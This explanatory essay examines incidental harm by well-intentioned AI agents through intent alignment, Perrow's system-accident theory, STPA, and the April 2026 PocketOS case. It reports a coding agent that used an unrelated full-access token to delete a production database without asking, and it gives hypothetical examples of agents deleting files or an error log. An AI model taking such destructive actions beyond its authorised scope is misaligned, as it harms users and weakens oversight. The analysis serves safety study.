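# Incidental harms from well-intentioned AI agents and the limits of intent-based safety

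## Incidental harm and reliance on an agent's intent

An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, software or machines to carry out a task, with little or no human input at each step. Incidental harm is unintended damage that an agent causes as a side effect of a task its user and developer endorse, where a side effect is any change to the world that the task did not require. Much AI safety work focuses on what agents are trying to do, by training them to have good aims and testing them for bad ones. Incidental harm is a problem for this approach because it can happen even when an agent's aims are good. How much protection good aims provide is partly a factual question, and the relevant evidence includes accidents, experiments and older work on industrial safety.

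Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions of "agent" and find autonomy in all of them, meaning roughly that the system plans and carries out a series of actions without step-by-step guidance. In many recent agents, a person describes the task in ordinary words, and a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text, decides which actions to take, in what order and how many as it works. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a financial agent that queries a database, fetches market data, runs a calculation and emails the result. Nobody writes that sequence down beforehand, so the person who sets the task approves a goal without seeing the steps, which are the source of side effects.

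### Four sources of harm

Suppose an office manager asks an agent to free up space on the company's shared drive, and by the end of the week the company has lost files it needed. This could have happened in at least four ways.

The deletion could be misuse, with the manager using the agent to get rid of invoices that an auditor had asked for. Or the agent could have a misaligned goal, one that its users and developers would reject. Perhaps its training rewarded it whenever users reported no problems, so it now tries to avoid complaints and deletes the folder where staff record its errors. In an error of execution, the agent correctly decides to keep the contracts and delete the duplicates, but then selects the wrong row. In the case of incidental harm, the agent finds a large folder that no one has opened for eleven months, sees no sign that anybody needs it, and deletes it. The folder held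 templates that the payroll program reads every January, so salaries go out late even though the agent did the job competently.

Real cases can be hard to classify. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study agents that operate a computer through its screen, and separate general mistakes (clicking Delete instead of Save) from deliberate action on a misread task. In their main example, a user wants a restricted account on a machine that people log into remotely. The agent thinks this requires changing the login settings for everyone, and makes the whole machine easier to attack. Jones and colleagues count this as an alignment failure because better execution alone would not fix it. Other researchers would call it an honest misunderstanding. Jones and colleagues tell the two kinds apart by reading the agent's written reasoning, which they admit is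 an imperfect guide to why it acted.

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), reserves "misalignment" for harm that an AI system knowingly causes against its developer's intent. If the system did not know, the paper calls the harm a "mistake". An agent that runs a power grid and overloads a line, unaware that the line needs maintenance, has made a mistake. The paper defines "know" very broadly, to include anything the system could in principle predict from what is inside it or went into its training, even if it cannot put it into words. By that definition, the office agent made a mistake if nothing on the drive hinted at payroll, but that label is much harder to defend if the agent had opened a note about the January templates and carried on.

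There is also a statistical way to cut things up. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, run a model many times on the same task and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's typical behaviour, and variance is the scatter around it. The paper interprets high bias as consistent pursuit of the wrong goal and compares high variance to industrial accidents. On multiple-choice, coding and safety tasks, with 2025 models such as Sonnet 4 and o3-mini, the share of error due to variance rose as the models reasoned longer and took more actions. This is some evidence that long tasks tend to go wrong through inconsistency. But incidental harm can also be consistent. An agent that always deletes folders unopened for eleven months will break payroll on every run, even though it has no bad goal.

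These labels don't measure how bad the harm is. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) makes this point about what it calls unintentional harm, a broader class covering any harmful behaviour by an agent whose operator did not seek the outcome. One of its examples is a badly configured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's server, which disrupts the server just as much as if the operator had intended it. The company sees a flood of traffic and cannot trace the account behind it.

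### Why instructions leave things out

The office manager could have saved the payroll templates by telling the agent to leave them alone, but only if the manager had thought of them first. Underspecification is the gap between what a person includes in an instruction and everything they care about.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the standard illustration. A designer wants a robot to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such hazard in advance. The robot can do this damage without any hostile aim. Its objective covers only the box, so it is in effect indifferent to the rest of the room and can cause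 a major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues suggest that the designer meant something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". They hoped for general methods that would prevent, or at least bound, the "incidental harm" an agent could do, and later researchers tried to express such methods as formulas. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, adds avoiding scratched furniture and collisions with people to the unstated constraints on the same job.

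In 1969, McCarthy and Hayes described a related difficulty in logic, the frame problem, which is how to state what an action changes without also stating everything it leaves alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, one for an object's colour after painting and one for its position after moving. If a red object is painted blue and then moved to the garden, the rules don't allow the conclusion that it is still blue, because they don't rule out that moving it changes its colour. Closing this gap takes almost M × N extra rules for M actions and N properties. Logicians have more or less solved this technical version by assuming that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Philosophers still argue about the wider question of how a reasoner could tell which consequences are relevant. A robot that takes a cup from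 a cupboard need not reconsider the room temperature, but it does need to consider that a spoon resting in the cup has moved too. Amodei and colleagues mention the connection only in a footnote, as an intuition. The two problems differ in that the frame problem concerns working out what an action changes, while the vase problem remains even if a robot predicts the breakage perfectly, because nothing in its objective penalises breaking the vase.

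People face the same gap when they deal with one another. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) observe that human contracts are usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete, and that people interpret them using a structure outside the contract. They propose research on AI that can do the same.

Current language models already know everyday facts, such as that vases break, but they may lack local knowledge. Shah and colleagues point out that medical staff often pass on key information by word of mouth, so an agent that sees only the digital records can make bad decisions. Longer instructions help up to a point, but Jones and colleagues argue that listing every constraint and expectation would defeat the purpose of giving instructions in ordinary language.

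### Intent alignment

If nobody can spell everything out, a natural hope is to build an agent that wants to get it right. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave this hope its most widely discussed definition in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), where he calls an AI system A aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific name "intent alignment", which helps because other writers use "alignment" more broadly.

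The definition concerns motives, not knowledge or ability. Christiano compares the AI to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what H wants. Such an assistant may misunderstand an instruction, fail to see that an action has a bad side effect, or see the side effect but not realise that H would mind. An assistant who buys apples for H, believing that H likes them, counts as aligned even if H prefers oranges. Better knowledge would make the assistant better but not more aligned. An aligned assistant would also consider asking first, weighing how much the choice matters to H against how annoying the question would be, and could misjudge that too.

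By this definition, the agent that deleted the payroll templates was aligned, which is consistent with Christiano's view that aligned does not mean perfect. He preferred the narrow definition because a broader one would include many problems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need totally different techniques. He also conceded that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system, and that "what H wants" is even harder. The definition also relates the agent to only one operator, H. A company whose server goes down under a price-monitoring agent is not H, so the agent protects that company only as far as H wants it to.

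### The case for relying on intent

Intent-based safety tries to make agents safe by giving them good aims and checking them for bad ones. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe alignment with human goals as a leading approach to safe AI among companies and academics, but warn that aligned systems remain open to catastrophic misuse. One example of the approach is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave. Askell and Carlsmith, who wrote much of the text, ask the models not to undermine appropriate human oversight and to act on good values. They also ask for competence, just as a person can have good values and be extremely good at a job. Developers do not usually rely on good aims alone. Google DeepMind's plan, for example, includes monitoring and access controls in case training for good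 aims fails.

The best argument for putting intent first is in Christiano's earlier essay *Corrigibility* (2017). He calls an agent corrigible, in a broad sense, if it helps people find and correct mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Christiano argues that an agent which acts on its overseer's current preferences will be corrigible without special machinery, provided the overseer wants it to be. For example, it turns off when the overseer presses the button because the overseer prefers that. Even an agent with a rough model of human wishes will predict that people want the off switch to work and do not want to be lied to, and smarter agents should get such predictions wrong less often. An agent that is slightly wrong about what its overseer wants also knows that the overseer would like it to improve its understanding, so errors tend to shrink. Christiano calls this a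 "broad basin of attraction" and concludes that developers only need to get close enough to the target.

A well-intentioned agent will try to avoid any harm that it foresees and expects people to mind, whereas a hostile one would look for ways around every safeguard. Good aims therefore make an agent much safer, even if they are not enough on their own.

The argument is strongest for errors that someone has a chance to correct. If the manager notices the first wrong deletion and tells a corrigible agent to stop, it will. But stopping does not restore the templates if the deletion was permanent, and it does not help if the problem first appears in January. Christiano himself grants that learned corrigibility does not adequately protect against robustness failures, where the learned behaviour itself proves unreliable.

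Tests that check only for bad intent can miss harm caused by mistake. In one test in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), an AI assistant can use an override code that will prevent a person's rescue, and an AI grader instructed to focus on intent then reads the transcript. If the assistant misunderstood the code and used it to try to save the person, the grader marks the behaviour as not harmful, even though the person dies. This rule is correct for testing whether an assistant chooses to kill, but someone who read only the scores could not tell an assistant that saves people from one that kills them through misunderstanding.

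Shah and colleagues accept a similar limit. They want overseers to know everything that the AI knew when it produced a plan, so that it cannot hide a side effect it has foreseen. This would not catch a side effect that the AI did not know about, such as unexpectedly destructive properties in a new compound. They class such cases as mistakes and leave mistakes out of their plan, because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, automatic checks on each action and staged release, works well when there is no adversary. They say it has already made severe harm from human mistakes, meaning significant harm to humanity, extremely unlikely, though they make exceptions for dangerous new technologies and military uses. This reasoning is plausible for harm on that scale, but it gives little reason to expect that agents will avoid smaller harms, such as losing a database. It also assumes that the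 people who deploy agents actually do the safety engineering.

### Misuse, accident and structural risk

The harms discussed so far each centre on a single agent or person. Analysts had mostly divided AI risks in a similar way, into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in unintended ways. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue that analysts should also consider structural risk, in which a technology changes people's situation and incentives in ways that can lead to harm without misuse or malfunction. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Although the trains ran as intended, their interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, which on one much-debated account helped to bring on the war and widen it.

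Changing the behaviour of one person or system could greatly reduce the chance of harm from misuse or an accident, but it would barely change the chance of harm when the risk is structural. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the analogy of an avalanche, where asking how the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

An event that first looks like an accident can turn out to have structural causes. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators initially blamed its vision system. Investigations found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that braking off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

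The word "accident" also tends to suggest that nobody is to blame. In the discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, one reader took the essay to mean that much of the danger lies in unintended but negligent harm, a category between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah disagreed that the word suggests nobody is to blame, because people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing.

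### What good intent may leave uncovered

A well-intentioned agent can still fall short in at least four respects. How often and how badly it does so should be tested on real cases.

- Does the agent know what its action will do? The office agent had no idea that a program read the folder. More capable agents will foresee more, but some facts are in nobody's files.
- How careful is it when it does not know? The agent could have asked, or moved the folder to an archive for a year at little cost. Wanting to help does not settle how much doubt should be enough to make it stop.
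- Does it have the authority? A manager may ask for more disk space without having any right to approve the loss of another department's records. An agent that is eager to finish may treat the technical ability to delete a file as permission to do so.
- What happens when many agents, people and programs act at once? Each may behave sensibly while the combination does the damage, and then better intent in any one of them changes little. Safety researchers knew such system accidents from nuclear power plants long before anyone had an AI agent to worry about.

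## Three Mile Island and the theory of system accidents

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody at the plant wanted to damage the reactor, and the operators mostly followed their training. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the case to describe system accidents, in which several small failures or normal behaviours interact and no single part is to blame. If Perrow is right, good intentions do little to prevent such accidents. Other safety researchers disagree about how avoidable they are, and some have recently applied the same ideas to AI agents.

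### The accident

The plant had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat from the reactor core to steam generators, where the heat boiled water in the secondary circuit, and the steam drove a turbine. Shortly after 4 a.m., the pumps that fed water to the steam generators stopped. Workers had been clearing a blockage in the equipment that purified this water, and water leaking into the air lines that controlled the equipment's valves probably caused the stoppage. The same problem had occurred at least twice before.

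The next few seconds went as the designers had planned. The turbine shut down automatically. The primary circuit could no longer get rid of its heat, so its pressure rose and a relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor also shut down automatically. That ended the chain reaction, but radioactive material in the core kept producing heat at about 6% of the reactor's earlier rate, so the core still needed cooling.

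Emergency pumps started to supply water to the steam generators, but closed valves blocked the flow. The valves had possibly been left closed after a test two days earlier. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. The crew took eight minutes to find the problem. Investigators concluded that this delay had no significant effect on the outcome, though it added to the confusion.

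The relief valve's failure mattered far more. The valve should have closed after 13 seconds, but it stuck open, and cooling water kept pouring out of the primary circuit. The valve's light on the control panel went out, so the operators assumed the valve had shut. But the light showed only whether electricity was reaching the mechanism that opened the valve. The electricity had gone off and the valve had not moved. The plant had installed this light after the valve had stuck open during earlier start-up tests.

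The operators also had no gauge for the water level around the core. The vessel was always full in normal operation, so a gauge seemed unnecessary, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. Operators relied instead on the level in the pressuriser, a tank attached to the primary circuit. Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began injecting about 1,000 gallons of water a minute, and the pressuriser level kept rising. The operators had been trained not to let this tank fill completely, because that would make the pressure hard to control, so one of them switched off one injection pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. But steam forming in the reactor was pushing more water into the pressuriser, so the tank looked full while the circuit was emptying.

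This decision made sense if the relief valve was closed, but there was evidence that it was open. The pressure was falling while the water level rose, a combination that one of the plant's managers later said he had never seen. The pipe beyond the valve was also too hot, but the operators discounted this because a leaking valve had kept it warm for some time. About 100 alarms went off within minutes, and one operator later said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away.

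By 5:41 a.m. the crew had also turned off the main coolant pumps, which were shaking badly because they were pumping steam as well as water. The water soon fell below the top of the core. At 6:22 someone closed a backup valve and stopped the leak, which had drained more than a third of the circuit's water in the first 100 minutes. The plant released little radiation. The NRC puts the average dose to the 2 million people nearby at about 1 millirem, compared with 6 for a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects.

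### Perrow's theory

The official inquiry, by the Kemeny Commission, cited human, institutional and mechanical failures in its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island*. The commission called the operators' training deficient but held that their improper actions had turned a minor incident into a serious one. Perrow disagreed about the operators. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he wrote, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in the essay *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

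Perrow summarises the theory in an encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*. He identifies four failures at Three Mile Island, any one of which the operators could easily have handled on its own. Three had happened before, and the fourth involved a newly installed safety device. But the operators could not cope with the combination, which nobody had foreseen. Perrow thinks that people at the company had not tried very hard to prevent accidents, but his more worrying conclusion is that an accident would have happened eventually even if they had.

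The theory explains this with two properties. Interactive complexity is the degree to which parts of a system can affect one another in ways its operators do not expect or cannot see. It tends to be high when parts sit close together, share connections, or give operators only indirect information, like the valve light. Tight coupling is a lack of slack, so that a disturbance spreads before anyone can step in. In a tightly coupled system, people cannot delay a step, change the order or easily find a substitute. Perrow places systems on a chart with these two properties as its axes:

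| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam: a failure is easy to understand, but may be impossible to stop | Nuclear plant: failures combine unexpectedly and spread quickly |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line: a fault in the middle does not interact with one near the end | University: surprises are common, but people can delay or reverse decisions |

System accidents belong mainly in the top right cell, where systems are both complex and tightly coupled. These systems need two kinds of management that are hard to combine. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to consult and only people at the top can see the whole system, but complexity requires local control, because the people closest to the equipment can best interpret a strange combination of small failures. Perrow found no clear solution except redesign, which usually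 makes the system less efficient. For systems that could kill hundreds of people at once, he recommended redesigning them, sharply scaling them back or abandoning them.

Extra safety devices do not necessarily help, since each is another part that can interact with the rest of the system. In 1966 the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan partly melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant.

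System accidents are rare, though, by Perrow's own count. According to the entry, the Chernobyl explosion, the Bhopal gas leak, the loss of the space shuttle Challenger and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. A bad outcome in a complicated system therefore doesn't show that nobody was at fault. The same caution should apply when a company attributes damage by its AI agent to an unforeseeable interaction.

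### High-reliability organisations

Other researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, started instead from the observation that some organisations do dangerous work for years with few disasters. They studied air traffic control, but their main example was the aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets on a short, crowded, moving deck. Roberts proposed asking how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically but did not, and calling it highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands.

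These researchers attributed the good record to agreement that safety comes first, constant learning from accidents and near misses, plenty of backup, and what Weick called a culture of reliability. This culture offers an answer to Perrow's dilemma about control, because if everyone has absorbed the same priorities, a junior crew member can decide on the spot and still act much as the commander would want. It is also the part of the theory closest to intent-based safety for AI, which relies on good values to guide an agent when nobody is there to instruct it.

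*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) weakens the carrier evidence. It points out that the researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights or divert aircraft, so the operations had slack and were not tightly coupled in Perrow's sense. The operations were also not very complex, since La Porte and a colleague reported that the crews "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". The paper adds that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate compared with many other risky activities. It also objects to Roberts's test because a catastrophe is possible every second in most hazardous work, so an organisation could have an accident every day and still pass.

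The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the theories more directly in 1993 by applying both to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system. *Accidents, Normal* reports that high-reliability theory fared worse. Training was often ineffective, organisations failed to learn from accidents or drew the wrong lessons, and the interests of particular groups took priority over safety. Sagan later argued that backups and safety devices might do more harm than good. Perrow is not a neutral reporter of this result, but Sagan's method is a fairer test than studying only organisations with good records. A defender of high-reliability theory could reply that none of these incidents ended in an accidental nuclear explosion.

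Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist who studies industrial disasters, raised a more basic objection in 1999 when he argued that Perrow's categories are too poorly defined to measure. For example, Perrow first lists the air transport system, including traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled, but later in the same entry he says that new rules on spacing and routes have loosened it somewhat. Dulac and colleagues treat air traffic control as a model of loose coupling. Experts who disagree this much about a well-studied system will probably struggle to place a new AI agent on Perrow's chart. They may also reason backwards, deciding that a system must have been complex because it had a surprising accident.

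### Safety as a control problem

Dulac and colleagues accept that complexity and coupling make accidents more likely, but reject Perrow's pessimism. In their view, Perrow considers only one engineering remedy, adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify the design, loosen the coupling, or fit an interlock that makes a dangerous action impossible. They can limit the damage without predicting its cause, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

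The engineer Nancy Leveson, who co-wrote the paper, developed a theory of accidents called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats safety as controlling a system so that it stays within certain limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. Under this theory, an accident happens when that control is lost, whether or not a part has broken.

The basic unit is a control loop. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a whole organisation, issues commands to a process and gets feedback about the results. It uses the feedback to form a process model, which is its picture of the current state of things, and chooses the next command based on that model. At Three Mile Island, the operators' process model was that the relief valve was closed and the core was under water. They cut the injection because of this model, and the feedback they relied on did not correct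 it. More conscientious operators with the same process model might have cut the flow just as quickly.

Leveson's approach also explains accidents in which every component meets its specification. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to turn off the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs were supposed to detect the ground, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected these signals, but nobody had put them in the software's requirements, and the software shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. A less serious failure occurred on the car ferries of Washington state, after a rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. When the ferries moved, the devices disabled the cars, and the ferry system came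 to a standstill until tow trucks arrived.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) uses this theory to look for accidents before they happen. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, or states of the system, that could lead to them. They then draw the control loops, look for unsafe control actions, and ask why each might occur. An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or applies it for the wrong length of time. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete. They illustrate them with an aircraft's automatic brakes, and the same types fit the office agent from earlier, which deleted payroll templates while freeing up space on a shared drive:

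| Problem with the command | Automatic brakes | Office agent's delete command |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | No braking after landing | The agent leaves old temporary files in place, and the drive fills up before payroll can save its results |
| Harmful in the circumstances | Braking during a normal take-off | The agent deletes templates that the payroll program still needs |
| Wrong time or order | Braking begins too late after touchdown | The agent deletes a folder before it has finished copying it to an archive |
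| Wrong duration | Braking stops before the plane has slowed enough | A clean-up job keeps running after it has freed enough space |

In the deletion of the templates, the controller is the agent and the process it controls is the shared drive. The agent's feedback consists of file names, sizes and last-opened dates. Because the folder has gone unopened for eleven months, the agent concludes that nobody needs it. But the dates show only past use, and the drive provides no feedback about whether anyone will need the folder in the future.

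An analyst would turn this into a constraint that the drive must keep a recoverable copy of any file that a person or program still uses. One way to enforce it is to take away the agent's delete command and let it move files only to an archive, which keeps them for at least thirteen months so that every yearly job has a chance to run. Another is to give the agent a list of the folders that each program reads. The archive is safer because it works even if the list is incomplete. But it uses storage, so the manager might have to pay for more space, and someone still has to check that restoring a file works.

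The manager and the agent form another loop. To stop the agent before the files are gone, the manager needs feedback, such as a list of planned deletions, and enough time to read it.

### What the methods find in AI agents

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to a similarly small agent, which resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, the user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent asks whether to move the meeting, and the user agrees. Without showing the user the email, the agent then writes to colleagues about the change and reveals the reason. There is no attacker, and each tool works as it should.

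From the analysis, Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements. The agent must promptly tell the other attendees about any change, and it must leave out private information unless the user allows it. They turn these into exact rules about which data may flow into which tool. A separate program would enforce the rules, so safety would not depend on the agent's judgement. In a simplified mathematical model of the system, automated checking quickly found leaks without the rules. With them, it found none in any sequence of steps up to a set length, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result is preliminary. It comes from a model rather than a test of a working product, and it depends on private data being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues limit their proposal to agents with narrow jobs, because it is hard to say precisely what a general-purpose agent must never do.

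Larger deployments raise problems in the organisation around the agent. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study an imaginary but realistic coding agent inside a leading AI company, with monitoring, human code review and limits on what the agent can access. Using STPA, they find that the safety team could correctly order an agent to stop but do so too late, because a warning sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI have described reviewing agents' activity after a session ends, so a warning about some code may arrive after the company has adopted it.

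Carlucci and colleagues also use a method for finding harm that comes from ordinary variation in people's work. Over several months, staff might grant more exceptions to the access rules, remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each change is reasonable, but all of them respond to the same pressure to work faster, so safeguards meant to back one another up weaken together. Reviewers also read the agent's explanation alongside its code, and may check whether the two match when they should be judging the code independently.

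These failures are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues worked only from public documents and did not confirm that any of the failures happens. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios and declined to rank any by likelihood or severity. STPA is a worst-case method, so it produces long lists of possible hazards without showing which deserve the most money. Leveson and Thomas report that it has found more problems than older methods in many comparisons. This is encouraging, but they are its main advocates, and the comparisons do not show that STPA reduces harm from AI agents.

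The methods can also reveal hazards in safety tools. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses a language model to perform STPA. One hazard it identifies is a report being emailed before validation errors are resolved. Perrow's warning about safety devices applies here too, because adding an AI checker also adds new interactions.

### Where the comparison with reactors is weak

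AI agents are not always tightly coupled. An agent tidying a shared drive can usually wait until morning for an answer, whereas operators could not pause the heat in a reactor core. If the drive has good backups and a recycle bin, the agent belongs near the universities on Perrow's chart, among the loosely coupled systems. An agent that can delete a live database, as one did at the company PocketOS in April 2026, leaves much less room for correction, and so does automated share trading of the kind involved in the 2010 flash crash. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) rightly says that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Because coupling depends so much on the setup, the people who deploy an agent can often loosen it more easily than the owners of a nuclear plant could.

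Agents are also less predictable than most industrial equipment. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that a reactor's protection system has to respond in the same way every time, whereas an agent may act differently when given the same task again. It warns that making an agent more capable does not necessarily make it more reliable. It is also hard to say whether an agent worked correctly, because it often has only an instruction in ordinary language instead of the kind of specification a valve has. *RL-STPA* (2026) finds that the steps of STPA fit engineered parts well but need reinterpreting for controllers that learned their behaviour.

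Systems with many agents are harder still. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) provides a checklist of ways people could lose control of an AI system, but develops it only for a simple control loop. It leaves systems with several AI agents, or with no single controller, to later work, though Perrow's theory would predict the most surprises in those systems.

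Finally, an AI agent may try to get around a safeguard, which a stuck valve cannot do. Carlucci and colleagues warn that their method for studying ordinary variation assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions, not working against the controls. A well-intentioned agent seems to fit that assumption, but it may no longer fit if it pursues its task so hard that it treats a safeguard as an obstacle.

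## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On the afternoon of Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings, payments and customer records for car-rental businesses. The agent was trying to get past an obstacle in a routine task, and nobody had asked it to delete anything. The case is unusually well documented because both the founder of PocketOS and its cloud provider published detailed accounts. The accounts agree on which command deleted the database but disagree on why the deletion was possible.

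### What happened

Jer Crane, the founder, described the incident the next day on the social network X, in a post titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in the company's staging environment, a version of the software used to test changes before customers see them. A login credential did not match, and the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a block of storage) at the cloud provider Railway.

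The agent needed an API token for this, a string of characters that lets one program give commands to another. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also let its holder delete storage. The agent sent Railway a single command containing the token and a volume's identifier. The command did not mention staging or production (the live system), and the volume held the production database. Railway's software deleted the volume without asking for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds and also wiped out the backups stored in the same volume.

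The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment system still billed them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. News reports describe an outage of more than 30 hours, though according to Crane, customers were working again with old records by then.

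Railway recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reports that Crane announced this on Sunday, while Farrant, in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*, says Monday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch, and Crane agrees. This makes the long wait harder to explain, because Crane also wrote in his post that he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes and that Cooper replied.

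### Which parts others confirmed

Mahmoud Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, gave the company's version in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete a production volume, that the command had no undo, and that the customer has all its data back. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* (2026) says Railway recovered "a more recent backup", which could leave a small gap in the data, but neither account mentions any permanent data loss.

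Crane is the main source for the other details, including the staging task, the mismatched credential, the nine-second duration and the agent's safety rules. Crane's post quotes the command and the agent's later explanation, but not the full session. Futurism cautioned that the account relies heavily on the AI's own diagnosis and so is not wholly reliable.

Crane and Railway disagree about the token and the backups. Crane wrote that every Railway token gives full control. Abdelwahab replied that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, but admitted that the set-up process did not make this choice obvious and that the token in this case covered the whole account. Crane also wrote that the backups were gone, citing Railway's documentation. This was a reasonable conclusion, because the documentation said that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but the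 data was not lost. According to Abdelwahab, Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable.

Crane and Railway each had an interest in their own version of events, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Railway had customers to reassure. Cooper blamed a "rogue customer AI" with a fully privileged token and an old part of Railway's system that lacked delayed deletion. Crane mostly blamed Cursor and Railway, but later told critics that PocketOS had made a mistake by keeping a production key on its computer. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data back* (2026) reported that the site had seen no statement from either company.

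### The control structure

In the terms of Leveson's theory, PocketOS gives a task to Cursor, which passes it to the model and runs the commands that the model chooses. Some of these go to Railway, which controls the volumes and their backups. There was an unsafe control action at every level:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | Missing constraint |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Leaves a token for the whole account where the agent can read it | An agent working in staging cannot reach production credentials |
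| Claude Opus 4.6 | Orders a deletion without checking what the volume holds | The model uses only credentials meant for its task, and deletes only what the user has asked it to delete |
| Cursor | Runs the command without the user's approval | A person approves destructive commands first |
| Railway's command interface | Deletes a production volume at once | Every deletion remains reversible for a fixed time |
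| Railway's backup system | Makes the backups look unavailable when the volume goes | Backups stay visible and restorable after a deletion |

Railway already had safeguards for people deleting volumes through its website. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, describes them. The software checks that the person is an administrator and, if the account has two-step login, asks for the second step. It then waits 48 hours and emails the administrators, who can cancel the deletion. None of these safeguards applied to commands sent directly by a program, as the agent's was.

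Railway's staff already knew about the difference. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer reported in *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) that they had used the same command to delete one of two conflicting volumes and had picked the one with the production data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the website. The reply did not mention disaster backups, so other customers may not get the kind of rescue that PocketOS got after a post with more than 6.8 million views.

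### Changing one thing at a time

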